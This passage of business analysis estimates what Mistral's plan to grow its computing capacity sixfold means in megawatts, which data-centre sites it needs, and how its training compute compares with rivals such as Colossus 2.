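Mensch's answer is for Mistral to grow faster, and he wrote in October that it would increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year and raise more capital.

He could mean electrical power or computing power. In October Mistral probably had between 44 and 54 MW, depending on whether its site at Les Ulis had opened on time. Six times that is between 264 and 324 MW, well above its existing target of 200 MW by the end of 2027. If he meant computing power, 200 MW could be enough, provided the new chips deliver between 1.4 and 1.9 times as much per megawatt as the old ones, which Vera Rubin chips might well do. The plan may therefore be the existing target restated and brought forward by a few months.

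Borlänge would supply only about 15 per cent of the extra capacity even if it opened on time. Mistral has announced few of the other sites it needs, and it will have to compete for them. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in September that Europe's shortage of data centres could grow more than sixfold within ten years, according to Huxiu.

If Mistral gives training the same share of its capacity as before, its next large model would have about 60 MW instead of 10. That increase should produce a much better model, but 60 MW is only about 6 per cent of what Colossus 2 had in September. Microsoft and the ECU buyers also have a claim on the new chips. Mistral will probably fix its overloaded servers before it catches up on quality, because new chips can be used to serve customers within days, while a new model takes months to train.
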